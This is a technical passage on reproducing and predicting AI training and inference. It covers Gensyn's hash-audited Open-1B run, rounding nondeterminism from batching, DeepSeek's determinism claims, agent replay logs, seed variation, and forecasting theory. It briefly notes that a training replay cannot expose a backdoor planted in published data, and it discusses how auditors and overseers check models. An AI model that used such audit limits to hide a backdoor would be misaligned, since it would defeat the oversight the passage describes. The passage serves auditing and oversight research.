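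These comparisons understate how much slower RepOps is than PyTorch, for two reasons. First, Open-1B does most of its multiplications with 8-bit whole numbers, which are faster than the 16-bit numbers in the PyTorch version. When both used 16-bit numbers on one machine, PyTorch was 12.2 times faster. Second, the comparisons leave out the hashes, which added about six seconds to every step. With hashing on, as in the real run, six machines processed 169,400 tokens a second, which makes PyTorch about 6.7 times faster.

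Much of this slowdown may be avoidable. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of the hashing time by calculating the hashes on the GPUs. Yang and colleagues forced GPU kernels to add numbers in a fixed order of balanced pairs, and 19 of the 27 kernels they tested ran within 10% of their unrestricted speed. But they tested only individual kernels on two types of NVIDIA GPU, not a complete training run that has to match across manufacturers.

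A full replay would take a single auditor months. One machine with eight GPUs, processing 42,100 tokens a second, would need

400,000,000,000 ÷ 42,100 ≈ 9.5 million seconds ≈ 110 days

The original run took about 28 days of computing on six such machines. Gensyn therefore wants many auditors to share the work. The checkpoints divide the run into about 810 intervals. For most of the run, a machine with eight GPUs would need about three hours to replay one interval, and an auditor with a single consumer GPU would need much longer.

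A developer could hide a change in one interval, so auditors who check only some intervals could miss it. If they checked 81 of the 810 intervals at random, they would have only a 10% chance of including the altered one. They need to check every interval to be sure that the published history produced the published model.

### What a successful replay proves

If every hash matches, auditors know that the stated initial weights, data and code produced these exact weights. The replay would expose a developer who secretly added training examples, but it wouldn't expose a backdoor in the published data, because it would reproduce the backdoor too. Knowing that a document was among the 332 million in the training collection also doesn't show what the model learned from it. Donaghy and colleagues' claim that an auditor can be certain which biases may be present in the model is therefore too strong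 if it means knowing how the model will behave.

The check also depends on the software that performs it. Donaghy and colleagues work for Gensyn and describe RepOps as proprietary. The original run and the audit both use this library, so an error in RepOps could affect both in the same way and leave the hashes matching. Matching hashes from independently written software would be stronger evidence. Writing such software is difficult but possible. Yang and colleagues reconstructed the arithmetic of NVIDIA's closed matrix library and matched its results bit for bit on three types of GPU, except where a bug they discovered in the library affected the results.

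Making Open-1B's training reproducible required slower arithmetic. Because of this and its limited resources, Gensyn trained the model on a tenth as many tokens as the comparable OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

### Why other people's requests can change an answer

Rounding also affects a model after training. A user can turn off random sampling by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable next token. With the same weights and context, this should give the same reply every time, but often it does not.

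A server usually processes several people's requests together in a batch to use the GPU more efficiently. The requests do not share any text, but the number of them affects how the software splits up its sums, and therefore how it rounds them. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first. The chosen token becomes part of the context for the next one, so the rest of the reply can also differ.

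*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model chose between "know" and "have". In one run, the probability was 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the other requests in a batch change a model's token probabilities when it runs on a single GPU. They ran each test question 50 times in batches with other questions, using four models and four types of GPU, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most probable tokens at each point. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The 0.01% figure is low partly because of tokens that the model would almost never choose, since about 90% of the recorded probabilities were below 0.1. Probabilities in the middle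 of the range varied much more.

The reason lies in how a model calculates probabilities. It gives each possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With only two tokens, whose scores are z₁ and z₂, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

A small change d in the difference between the scores changes the probability p by about p(1 − p)d. If d is 0.1, a probability of 50% rises to about 52.5%, but a probability of 99% rises only to about 99.1%. A model's output is therefore more repeatable when one token has nearly all the probability at each step than when the top tokens often have similar probabilities. Longer replies are less repeatable because they include more steps where the probabilities are close.

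The effect on complete replies can be large. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on 500 mathematics problems at temperature zero, in 12 set-ups that varied in batch size and in the number and type of GPUs. Replies to more than 90% of the problems differed between set-ups when the model ran in a common 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% when it ran in 32-bit arithmetic. Because the set-ups varied in hardware as well as batch size, these figures do not isolate the effect of other requests.

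The share of correct answers varied much less than the wording. In the 16-bit format, its standard deviation across the 12 set-ups was about one percentage point. On a harder test the standard deviation was about nine points, but that test had only 30 problems, so each answer changed the score by more than three points.

Nobody has a simple rule for which batch size gives the most repeatable results. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. These results do not directly contradict each other, because Fu and colleagues repeated runs with the same batch size on one GPU, while Yuan and colleagues compared different numbers of GPUs.

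### What batch-invariant kernels fix

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same bits whatever else is in the batch. An outside predictor then doesn't need to know the other requests in the batch, which users of a chatbot cannot see. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels that made matrix multiplication about 20% slower, according to Cooper and colleagues. The open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang also offer modes for this purpose, and *Vosti* (2026), a paper on deterministic inference, cites the documentation for both.

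The Thinking Machines kernels can still give different results on different types of GPU. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels in which the order of addition depends only on the size of the problem. They used only arithmetic whose rounding an industry standard specifies exactly, and they did not use speed tests to choose the settings. In seven test cases, the results were identical on three types of NVIDIA GPU and for every batch size tested up to 64. The kernels cover a model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic. Other parts, such as the attention mechanism that relates words in the context to one another, may still vary between GPUs.

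An alternative is to make rounding errors so small that they rarely matter. Yuan and colleagues stored weights in 16 bits but calculated in 32 bits, which reduced the share of differing replies to below 3.4%. That may be enough for comparing test scores, but it does not guarantee an exact replay. When Cooper and colleagues tested this method on their seven cases, none gave identical bits on all three GPUs.

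None of these methods helps if the input has changed. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the software for one Llama model automatically inserted the date into its instructions, so runs before and after midnight received different text. In some comparisons, this alone accounted for differences in up to 37.6% of prompts. Someone who had saved only the user's question would not have seen the date change and would probably have attributed the differences to the hardware.

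### DeepSeek's claim of determinism

Open-1B is tiny compared with leading models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters active for each token, this took over 2,000 times as much computation as training Open-1B. Yang and colleagues write that DeepSeek has made its training system deterministic from end to end, which would show that determinism is practical at the largest scale.

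DeepSeek says in its own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that it has written deterministic, batch-invariant kernels for every stage from initial training to use, with little loss of speed. It replaced NVIDIA's matrix library with its own. Where parallel processors used to add their results in order of arrival, each now writes to a separate area of memory, and the software adds the results in a fixed order. These changes address well-known causes of variation, but the report's sections on infrastructure and training include no comparison of two complete runs and no hashes that an outsider could check.

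DeepSeek also rounds some gradients up or down at random to reduce the data sent between GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues point out that random rounding prevents bitwise reproducibility unless the random numbers come from a generator like theirs, whose output depends only on the seed and position. DeepSeek may use such a generator, but does not mention one in its description of the rounding.

DeepSeek's engineers can therefore probably repeat many of their calculations exactly on their own machines. The company does not claim that the results would match on every kind of chip, which may be one reason its overhead is so much lower than Gensyn's. Outsiders cannot check this by replaying a training run, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but not the full training data.

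### Replaying an agent

An AI agent acts by calling tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and the results become part of its context. An investigator who has only the model's weights and the user's request therefore lacks much of the agent's history. Suppose an agent looks up the price of a train ticket, finds that it is $80, and buys it. If the investigator runs the agent again an hour later and the price is $95, it may not buy the ticket, even though the model and the arithmetic are the same.

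| Part of the history | How it can differ in a second run | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and settings | The software inserts a new date, or the developer edits the instructions | The exact text, model version and settings |
| Sampled tokens | New random draws or different rounding | Every token in order |
| Tool results and web pages | Pages, prices and files change | The content itself, not just the address |
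| Timing | A tool is too slow, or two results arrive in a different order | The order of events, including interruptions |
| Stored memory | Later sessions have added or deleted notes | A copy from the start of the session |

DeepSeek keeps logs of this kind while training agents, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. Its computers may interrupt any task for a more urgent one, so the software saves each token as soon as the model generates it. After an interruption, the model continues from the saved tokens.

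Restarting each interrupted reply with new random draws would bias the results towards short replies. For example, suppose a model is equally likely to produce a reply of 100 tokens or 1,000, and each token has a 0.1% chance of being interrupted. The short reply has a 90% chance of finishing and the long one has a 37% chance. If the software restarted after every interruption, about 71% of the finished replies would be short, instead of half.

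DeepSeek also logs every command its agents run and the result. When a task resumes, the software returns the stored results for commands that have already finished. This saves time and avoids the errors that could come from rerunning a command that has already changed something, such as one that sends a payment. DeepSeek says it can faithfully reproduce any past session from its log.

A log of the tokens gives the agent's exact words without rerunning the model, but rerunning it is useful for checking the log. If the arithmetic is reproducible and the log includes the random draws, an investigator can confirm that this model would have chosen each of those tokens. An altered log would probably fail the check.

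Logs are less useful for working out what the agent would have done under other circumstances. An investigator might remove one sentence from the instructions to see whether the agent would still have bought the ticket. If the agent then opens a different website, the log won't contain the result, because the agent didn't visit that site in the original run. From that point on, the investigator needs a live or simulated website, and the test is no longer a replay.

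### Replay and forecasting

Replay does not give a forecast earlier or with less computation than the run itself. Gensyn's auditors can start only once the run has produced a checkpoint, and if the computation has no shortcut, they must do at least roughly as much work as the original. Someone with faster machines and the full plan for the run could finish it first, but only by training the model themselves.

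After training, a developer can predict a model's reply to a known input exactly by running a copy that uses the same random draws and rounds its sums the same way. But a developer who can test a perfect copy of an email agent on any message still cannot know which messages the agent will receive tomorrow.

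## Measuring how much small differences change the trained model

An exact replay of training requires a complete record, but someone may have only an approximate history, such as the right documents in an unknown order. This may be enough to predict the trained model if small differences fade during training, but it is much less useful if they grow. Researchers can test which happens by training the same model several times, changing one thing each time, and comparing the results.

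### The textbook horizon

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. An error of 10⁻⁸ that doubles at every step reaches 1 after about 27 steps. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds only about 10 steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. In general, an error of size δ reaches 1 after about

N ≈ ln(1/δ) / Λ

steps. Here Λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate of growth per step, which is about 0.69 for an error that doubles. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives this formula and connects it with the work of Edward Lorenz, who in 1963 found such growth in a three-variable model of moving air. It limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, however accurate the measurements.

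Errors can also shrink. The learner with one weight moves halfway to each target, so if two copies receive the same lessons, the difference between them halves with each lesson. A difference of 1 falls below 0.001 after ten lessons. Someone who was wrong about the starting weight could still predict this learner well from its recent lessons.

Training can magnify errors in one place and shrink them in another. Suppose a model has one weight w and its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is

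ℓ(w) = (w² − 1)²

This loss has two valleys, at −1 and 1, with a ridge between them at 0. Each training step moves w downhill by the slope times a learning rate η. Where the loss has curvature h, a step multiplies a small difference between two copies by about 1 − ηh. If η is 0.05, differences grow by 20% per step at the ridge (h = −4) and shrink by 40% per step at the bottom of a valley (h = 8). Two copies that start at 0.001 and −0.001 therefore end in different valleys. Once a copy has reached 0.9, changing its weight by the same 0.002 makes almost no difference to where it ends.

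### Changing a single weight

Real networks have far too many weights for anyone to draw the ridges and valleys, so Kwok and colleagues looked for them by experiment. They used ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, and trained it to sort photographs into ten classes. Each experiment had four steps:

1. Choose the initial weights and train the network up to step t.
2. Copy it, and make a small change to the weights of one copy.
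3. Train both copies to the end on the same batches in the same order, with deterministic arithmetic.
4. Compare the two final networks.

When they skipped the change, the two copies ended up exactly identical, so any difference between them had to come from the change.

The distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to whether the networks differ in any way that matters. Kwok and colleagues therefore also measured the loss barrier, which shows whether two networks lie in the same valley. They mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions and recorded how far the loss rose along the way:

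B = max over α of [ ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′) ]

Here θ and θ′ are the two sets of final weights, ℓ is the loss on the training data, and α runs from 0 to 1. In the example with two valleys, the weights −1 and 1 both have a loss of 0, but the point halfway between them has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1. There is no barrier between 0.9 and 1.1. For real networks, Kwok and colleagues calculated the loss at 11 evenly spaced values of α.

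Kwok and colleagues found that changing about one weight in a million before the first training step was enough to produce a barrier between the final networks. The same small changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training, around step 125 of 25,000. Halfway through, only a very large change, equal to 10% of the scale of the initial weights, produced a barrier.

The single-weight change was much smaller than the differences that hardware rounding causes, so rounding alone should produce a different network, at least for this kind of model.

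The two networks in a pair still had nearly the same loss, and test accuracy was between 88% and 90% across all the settings, so a predictor who needed only the accuracy could have got it from either copy. But the networks were not just reordered versions of each other. When Kwok and colleagues tried to match the units of one to those of the other, the barriers did not fall, although a better matching method might lower them. They also averaged the outputs of the two copies. The more the copies differed internally, the more accurate this average was, which suggests that they were making different mistakes.

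Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start and using a wider network with fewer layers both made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the barriers caused by changes at the very beginning. The evidence on batch size is unclear, because the paper's main text says that larger batches improved stability, while an appendix says that they led to higher barriers.

### Why the textbook formula does not carry over

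Kwok and colleagues tracked the barrier and the distance between the two copies during training, and neither grew exponentially. The size of the original change also made almost no difference to the curves. If errors had grown exponentially throughout training, a predictor could have used the formula to work out how precise a record of the history has to be.

In one of their tests with a larger image network, ResNet-50, changes of 0.001% and 1% of the initial scale led to final distances between the copies of 39.4 and 40.4. Making the change a thousand times smaller reduced the final distance by less than 3%. The barrier was zero to two decimal places in both cases, so the weights had moved well apart without leaving the valley.

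In other networks, small differences do grow exponentially for a while. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) measured this growth in small, simple networks and found that none of the starting points led to it at low learning rates, but almost all did at high ones. A follow-up, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), reports that these networks learned fastest at about the learning rate where nearly every starting point had become sensitive to small differences. A developer could make such a network more predictable by lowering the learning rate, but training would then take more computing time.

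Nobody can yet calculate a prediction horizon for a large model's training from a formula like this, so researchers have to measure how sensitive a particular training procedure is.

### When more training makes a model less stable

Most developers who adapt a model start from one that someone else has trained. The first, general stage of training is called pre-training, and further training on a narrower task is called fine-tuning. ResNet-20 became steadily more stable as training went on, so one might expect a thoroughly pre-trained model to be very stable during fine-tuning.

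This was true of ResNet-50. Kwok and colleagues found that after full pre-training, even changes of 1% of the initial scale led to barriers of 0.01 or less. But language models did not always follow this pattern. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, an older kind of language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pre-training. On two of five language tasks, the barriers were largest when fine-tuning started from the last checkpoint. They saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned OLMo, a model with a billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

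They suggest that a model may fit its pre-training data so closely that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this. Each fine-tuning result is an average of only two runs. In the fine-tuned language models, the distance between two models' weights was also almost unrelated to the barrier between them. An auditor who finds that two of these models have similar weights therefore can't conclude that they lie in the same valley.

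### Similar scores, different answers

A barrier shows that two networks are different solutions, but an overseer usually cares about what the models do. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied this by training language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It added 45 training runs to five existing ones, giving ten runs of each size. The seed changed both the initial weights and how the training text was split into batches.

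For each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly consistent between seeds. The individual answers were less so. To compare them, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two models agree, and c is the share expected by chance. At the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If the models choose each of four options equally often, c is 0.25, so a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% of questions. Two models with almost the same score could then disagree on more than a third of the test.

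Two of the ten largest models had loss spikes during training and finished with unusually low accuracy. Statistics of their weights began to differ from those of the other runs long before their scores fell, which suggests that a developer might be able to spot a bad run early. So far this does not work well in practice. Van der Wal and colleagues needed data from at least the first 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps (84%) to predict final accuracy reliably.

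Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten runs of each size to see when the models grew apart. They compared the probabilities that two models gave to every possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) ln[ p(s) / q(s) ]

The sum runs over every token s, and p and q are the two models' probabilities. If the models agree completely, the result is 0. If one gives two tokens probabilities of 70% and 30% and the other gives each 50%, it is about 0.08. The average over many pieces of text changed in four phases:

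| Training step | Difference between seeds | What the models' predictions reflect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Almost equal probabilities for all tokens |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | The first use of context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | Growing ability to use earlier text |

The models' predictions of real text improved throughout, even in the third phase, so a falling loss doesn't show that two runs are becoming more alike. In the last phase, runs of larger models became similar again faster, while runs of the smallest models ended about as different as they had started. One of the five runs at 410 million parameters was an outlier in *PolyPythias*, so the average for that size may partly reflect an unstable run.

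Fehlauer and colleagues also found that how closely the models agreed varied widely from word to word. By the end of training, the models agreed fairly well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they were further apart on rare tokens than they had been before training. A second training run is therefore likely to be a better guide to the first run's grammar than to its handling of unusual names or facts.

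### Abilities that only some runs learn

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that, on some tasks, scores across seeds form two peaks rather than a narrow spread around an average. One peak consists of runs that learned the task, and the other of runs that did not.

Training a large model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained language model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They then trained it further on a mixture of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with different random weights each time:

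| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Results of the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most scored close to 0% |
| 10% | One group scored close to 0%, another 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All scored around 25% or more |

Guessing gives 25%, so a score of 0% means that a model did not produce valid answers. Many of the runs in the higher group had learned little more than the format. With a 10% share, the average over all 80 runs would fall between the groups, where few models scored. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently learned the format from the same mixture.

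A pass mark can split a smooth range of ability into two groups, and critics have explained other sudden jumps in AI performance this way. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the loss on the correct answers, which has no pass mark, and found two peaks there as well. The loss on the training data had only one peak, so a developer who watched only that curve would not know which group a run would end up in.

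In another experiment, they trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. All the example questions fitted two rules. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "The dog that can swim will bark", the correct rule gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" and the other gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?". With six-layer models and one of the training mixtures, most of the 80 runs always applied the correct rule to new sentences, while some always applied the wrong one, even though they had all trained on the same kind of data.

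The MMLU experiment changed only part of a trained model, so it may not show how much complete training runs would vary. The grammar experiment does not have this problem, but its models were small and its language was artificial.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used the ten runs of each size from *PolyPythias* to look for what changes inside a model when it gains an ability. In one task, the model saw a sequence of numbers from 1 to 9, then the same sequence again up to 8, and had to predict the 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned it, but at different points in training.

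In each run, the probability of the right answer jumped within a short interval. At the same time, some of the model's attention heads, the parts that select which earlier tokens to use, went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing it on a few relevant tokens. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the improvement in the checkpoint just before the jump by copying in the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after it.

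The experiment shows that the earlier checkpoint could already do most of the task and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. This method cannot forecast training, because the researchers needed the later checkpoint to know which patterns to copy. In artificial tasks where they knew the right pattern in advance, they could build it into the model, which then learned almost immediately. With natural text, nobody knows the right pattern beforehand, and it is still hard to predict when a particular run will learn it.

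### How far scores vary

An average over many tests usually varies less than any single test, because some of the differences cancel out. If the scores on 16 tests vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 2 points, their average has a standard deviation of half a point. This helps explain why reports of seed variation differ so much. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that randomness can change accuracy by 2 to 4% in models with 1.3 billion parameters. But in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the average over a group of tests had a standard deviation across three seeds of about half a point at 1.34 billion parameters, and less than 0.1 points at 3.33 billion.

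*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) shows both kinds of result in the same 3-billion-parameter models. It tested whether a model benefits from an extra stage of training on artificial strings before it sees any text. Across three seeds, the models without this stage had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and adding the stage raised the average by 1.7 to 1.9 points each time. On a grammar test, the models without the stage varied by 1.6 points, and the effect of adding it ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. One seed would have been enough to predict the effect on the average score, but not whether grammar would get better or worse.

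The variation can be much larger in fine-tuning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. They spent several weeks interpreting small differences between versions trained on different data. Then they trained one version three times, changing only the seed, and the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured.

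In the run with the low score, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the instructions asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs, and the score on logic questions was about 20 points lower. But all three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words. The similar length is better evidence of stability than the shared language, because a model that already reasons entirely in Greek cannot score higher on that measure.

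Three runs are too few to show much about the size of the variation. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. That interval is also valid only if scores follow a bell curve, which they don't if one run in three fails in a distinct way, as these results might suggest.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a standard formula to estimate how many runs they would have needed to compare two training methods properly:

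n ≥ 2 × ( (1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ )²

Here n is the number of runs per method needed for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of Δ at the usual 5% significance level, and σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ at 4.4, detecting a difference of 6.3 points would have taken about 11 runs per method, and detecting one of 3.2 points about 40. But σ is very uncertain. Across its interval, the number of runs per method needed to detect the larger difference ranges from 3 to about 400.

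### How to test an approximate history

A predictor with an incomplete record can test how much the missing details matter by training several models that all fit what the predictor knows, then checking whether the behaviour in question is the same in all of them.

1. Train twice with nothing changed. If the results differ, the hardware or software is adding differences of its own.
2. Vary whatever is missing from the record. If the data order is unknown, shuffle it. If some documents are unknown, try different plausible ones. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, choosing a different random selection of documents moved the larger model's average score more than changing the training seed did.
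3. Test every model on the same questions, including some unlike the training data. Record the score on each task, the individual answers, the loss on the correct answers, and how many replies have the right format.
4. Plot each run as a separate point before calculating any averages. Look for groups, outliers and effects that change direction from one seed to another.

The number of runs depends on what the predictor wants to know. If the results form a single group and roughly follow a bell curve, three runs can be enough to predict a stable average. The 95% range for the next run is

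mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where s is the standard deviation between the runs so far, and t is a standard value that allows for their small number (4.3 for three runs, 2.3 for ten). The three average scores from *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* give a range of about 53 to 55.5 for a fourth run. The three Greek scores give about 52 to 96, which is hardly a prediction at all.

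Finding out whether some runs fail completely takes more. If a third of runs fail, there is a 30% chance that three runs will all succeed and hide the problem. If runs fail independently, the numbers needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure are:

| Share of runs that fail | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 3 | 8 |
| 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |

A small sample can also prevent the usual checks from detecting outliers. *PolyPythias* counted a run as an outlier if it was more than two standard deviations from the mean. In a group of five or fewer runs, no run can be that far from the mean, because an extreme result also increases the standard deviation.

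An average is stable enough to use if the runs form one group and vary by less than the error the predictor can accept. If they form two groups, the predictor should give the probability of each. Suppose 14 of 20 runs learn a task and score about 90%, and the other six score about 0%. A 70% chance of learning the task is a much better forecast for the next run than a score of about 63%. Anyone who can use the finished model can test which group it belongs to.

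Starting all the runs from one partly trained checkpoint would save money, but it could miss much of the variation, because Kwok and colleagues found that training is most sensitive at the very beginning. This method is better suited to someone who knows that checkpoint and is unsure only about what happened afterwards.

Few people can follow this procedure for the largest models. Repeated runs are rare even for much smaller ones. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 210 billion tokens, but the intermediate checkpoints were not public. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on more than 150 times as many tokens, and repeating a run of that size even twice would be extremely expensive.

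In the smaller experiments, larger models learned the same abilities earlier and more reliably, which gives some reason to expect that large models vary less on tasks they can learn easily. The experiments provide much less evidence about abilities that a frontier model can only just learn. Zhao and colleagues found that results fell into two groups mainly when models were just large enough, or had just enough data, to learn a task. If the same is true of frontier models, a developer's newest model may have or lack a particular ability partly by chance, and the developer cannot tell from a single training run how likely the other outcome was.

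## Choosing what to predict

Van der Wal and colleagues found that two training runs of the same model can have almost the same average score and still disagree on more than a third of the questions. We can therefore predict a new run's average score much better than its individual answers.

A bounded predictor can often gain accuracy in this way, by asking for less than the exact output. Suppose a company's chatbot answers 10,000 customer questions a day and can pay refunds:

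| What to predict | Example | What the predictor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact output | The wording of tomorrow's 500th reply | The current state, the question and the random draws |
| Average | About 1% of tomorrow's replies will be wrong | A sample of past replies, and similar questions tomorrow |
| Probability | This reply has a 20% chance of being wrong | Past results on questions like this one |
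| Range of conditions | The chatbot is reliable on questions about delivery times | Tests on many kinds of question |
| Bound | No refund will exceed $50 | A limit in the payment software |

Averages are easier to predict because individual differences tend to cancel out, as they do in the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10²⁵ air molecules. Nobody can predict the path of any one molecule beyond a few collisions, but the temperature of the room barely changes from one minute to the next.

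The differences cancel only if they are mostly independent. If the company's returns policy changes and the chatbot still has the old version, it will give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about returns, and the average can jump overnight.

### Simple rules for complicated systems

Some computations with no known shortcut still have large-scale features that are easy to forecast. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such features in the 256 simplest cellular automata. They divided each row of cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single value, which is called coarse-graining. A coarse-graining works if some rule can predict these values without the discarded detail:

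C(A^(Tt)(x)) = B^t(C(x))

Here x is the starting row, A is the original rule, C is the summary and B is the new rule. Running A for T × t steps and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising the starting row and then running B for t steps.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black.

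Three adjacent cells can all be black only if those cells and one more on each side were all black one step earlier. Two steps before that, all nine cells in the block and its two neighbouring blocks must have been black. So a block is black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, which has a shortcut. A block is black after 3n steps exactly when it and the n blocks on each side all started black. To find out whether a block will be black in row 3,000, a person only has to check 2,001 blocks in the starting row.

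The forecast leaves out every pattern narrower than three cells, and nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is a stronger test, because it can simulate any computer and Israeli and Goldenfeld count it as proven irreducible. They found a predictable summary of it, but a trivial one. The five-cell pattern white, black, white, black, white can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. This bound is firm, but it is useful only to someone who needs to know whether that pattern will appear.

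They found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules by trying different block sizes and summaries until one met the condition. They failed for the other 16, including Rule 30, and did not know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. Trying every possible summary of a large neural network would be hopeless, so researchers usually choose a promising quantity and test whether it is predictable.

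### How much of the past a forecast needs

A predictor can also save memory by ignoring the distant past. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) showed in *Prediction with a Short Memory* how much accuracy a predictor loses this way for any sequence of observations. The loss depends on the mutual information I, the number of bits that the past and future share. For example, if a machine picks ten random bits once and then repeats them forever, I is 10.

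They compared the best predictor that sees only the last ℓ observations with the best predictor that sees the whole past. The first has an average disadvantage of at most I/ℓ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits. To keep the average error below ε, a predictor therefore needs at most

ℓ = I/ε

observations. If I is 1,000 bits and ε is 0.1, the last 10,000 observations are enough.

To see why, suppose one predictor has no record of the past and another has a complete one, and both predict each of the next 10,000 observations in turn. Whenever the first predictor does worse than the second, the new observation gives it some information about the past. It can gain at most 1,000 bits this way, so on average it does worse by at most 0.1 bits per observation. The argument holds however far back the relevant events were.

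The theorem assumes the predictor already knows the right probabilities for every possible window of ℓ observations. Learning them by counting takes about d^(ℓ+1) example sequences, where d is the number of possible values of each observation. Even if each observation is a single bit, a window of 10,000 observations would need about 10³⁰¹⁰ sequences. A table of the probabilities would also be far too large to store.

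A cleverer method does not always reduce the data needed for prediction. Assuming a conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems, Sharan and colleagues proved that for some sequences, the data any efficient algorithm needs grows exponentially with I/ε. Human text has much more structure than these worst cases, so language models can learn to predict it from far less data.

A predictor with a small average error can also make a few very large errors. An average of 0.1 bits over 10,000 predictions allows 100 predictions to be wrong by 10 bits each, if the rest are perfect. An error of 10 bits could mean giving a probability of about one in 1,000 to something that was certain to happen. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete a folder when a project ends, and the project ends 20,000 observations later. A predictor that is given only the last 10,000 observations could forecast nearly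 every action correctly but miss the deletion.

Sharan and colleagues warn that average error is a poor measure when connections between distant steps matter. They suggest scoring predictors only at chosen steps. For an agent, an overseer could choose the steps where the agent sends money or deletes files.

### Predicting when a system will succeed

An overseer often needs to know only whether the result of a system's actions will be acceptable, not what the system will do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls such a result valid, which can mean correct, safe or anything else that people can measure. It compares six imaginary self-driving systems, A to F, which all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. A's success can be predicted well from how winding the road is, and B's from fog. Predicting success for C or D requires both facts, and no simple formula based on them works for E or F.

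The paper's measure of unpredictability, Q, depends on the predictor's budget, here the number of road conditions it can use. Someone who forecasts a 62.5% chance of success for every journey has an average squared error of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23. For A, knowing one road condition reduces this error substantially, so a passenger could use A on straight roads and drive themselves on winding ones. A passenger in E knows little more than the average success rate.

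The paper calls the conditions in which a system is predictably valid its validity envelope. Formally, this is a set of cases in which average validity is at least ω and the predictor's average penalty is at most σ. Both conditions matter because a system could do well on average in a region where its failures were impossible to anticipate.

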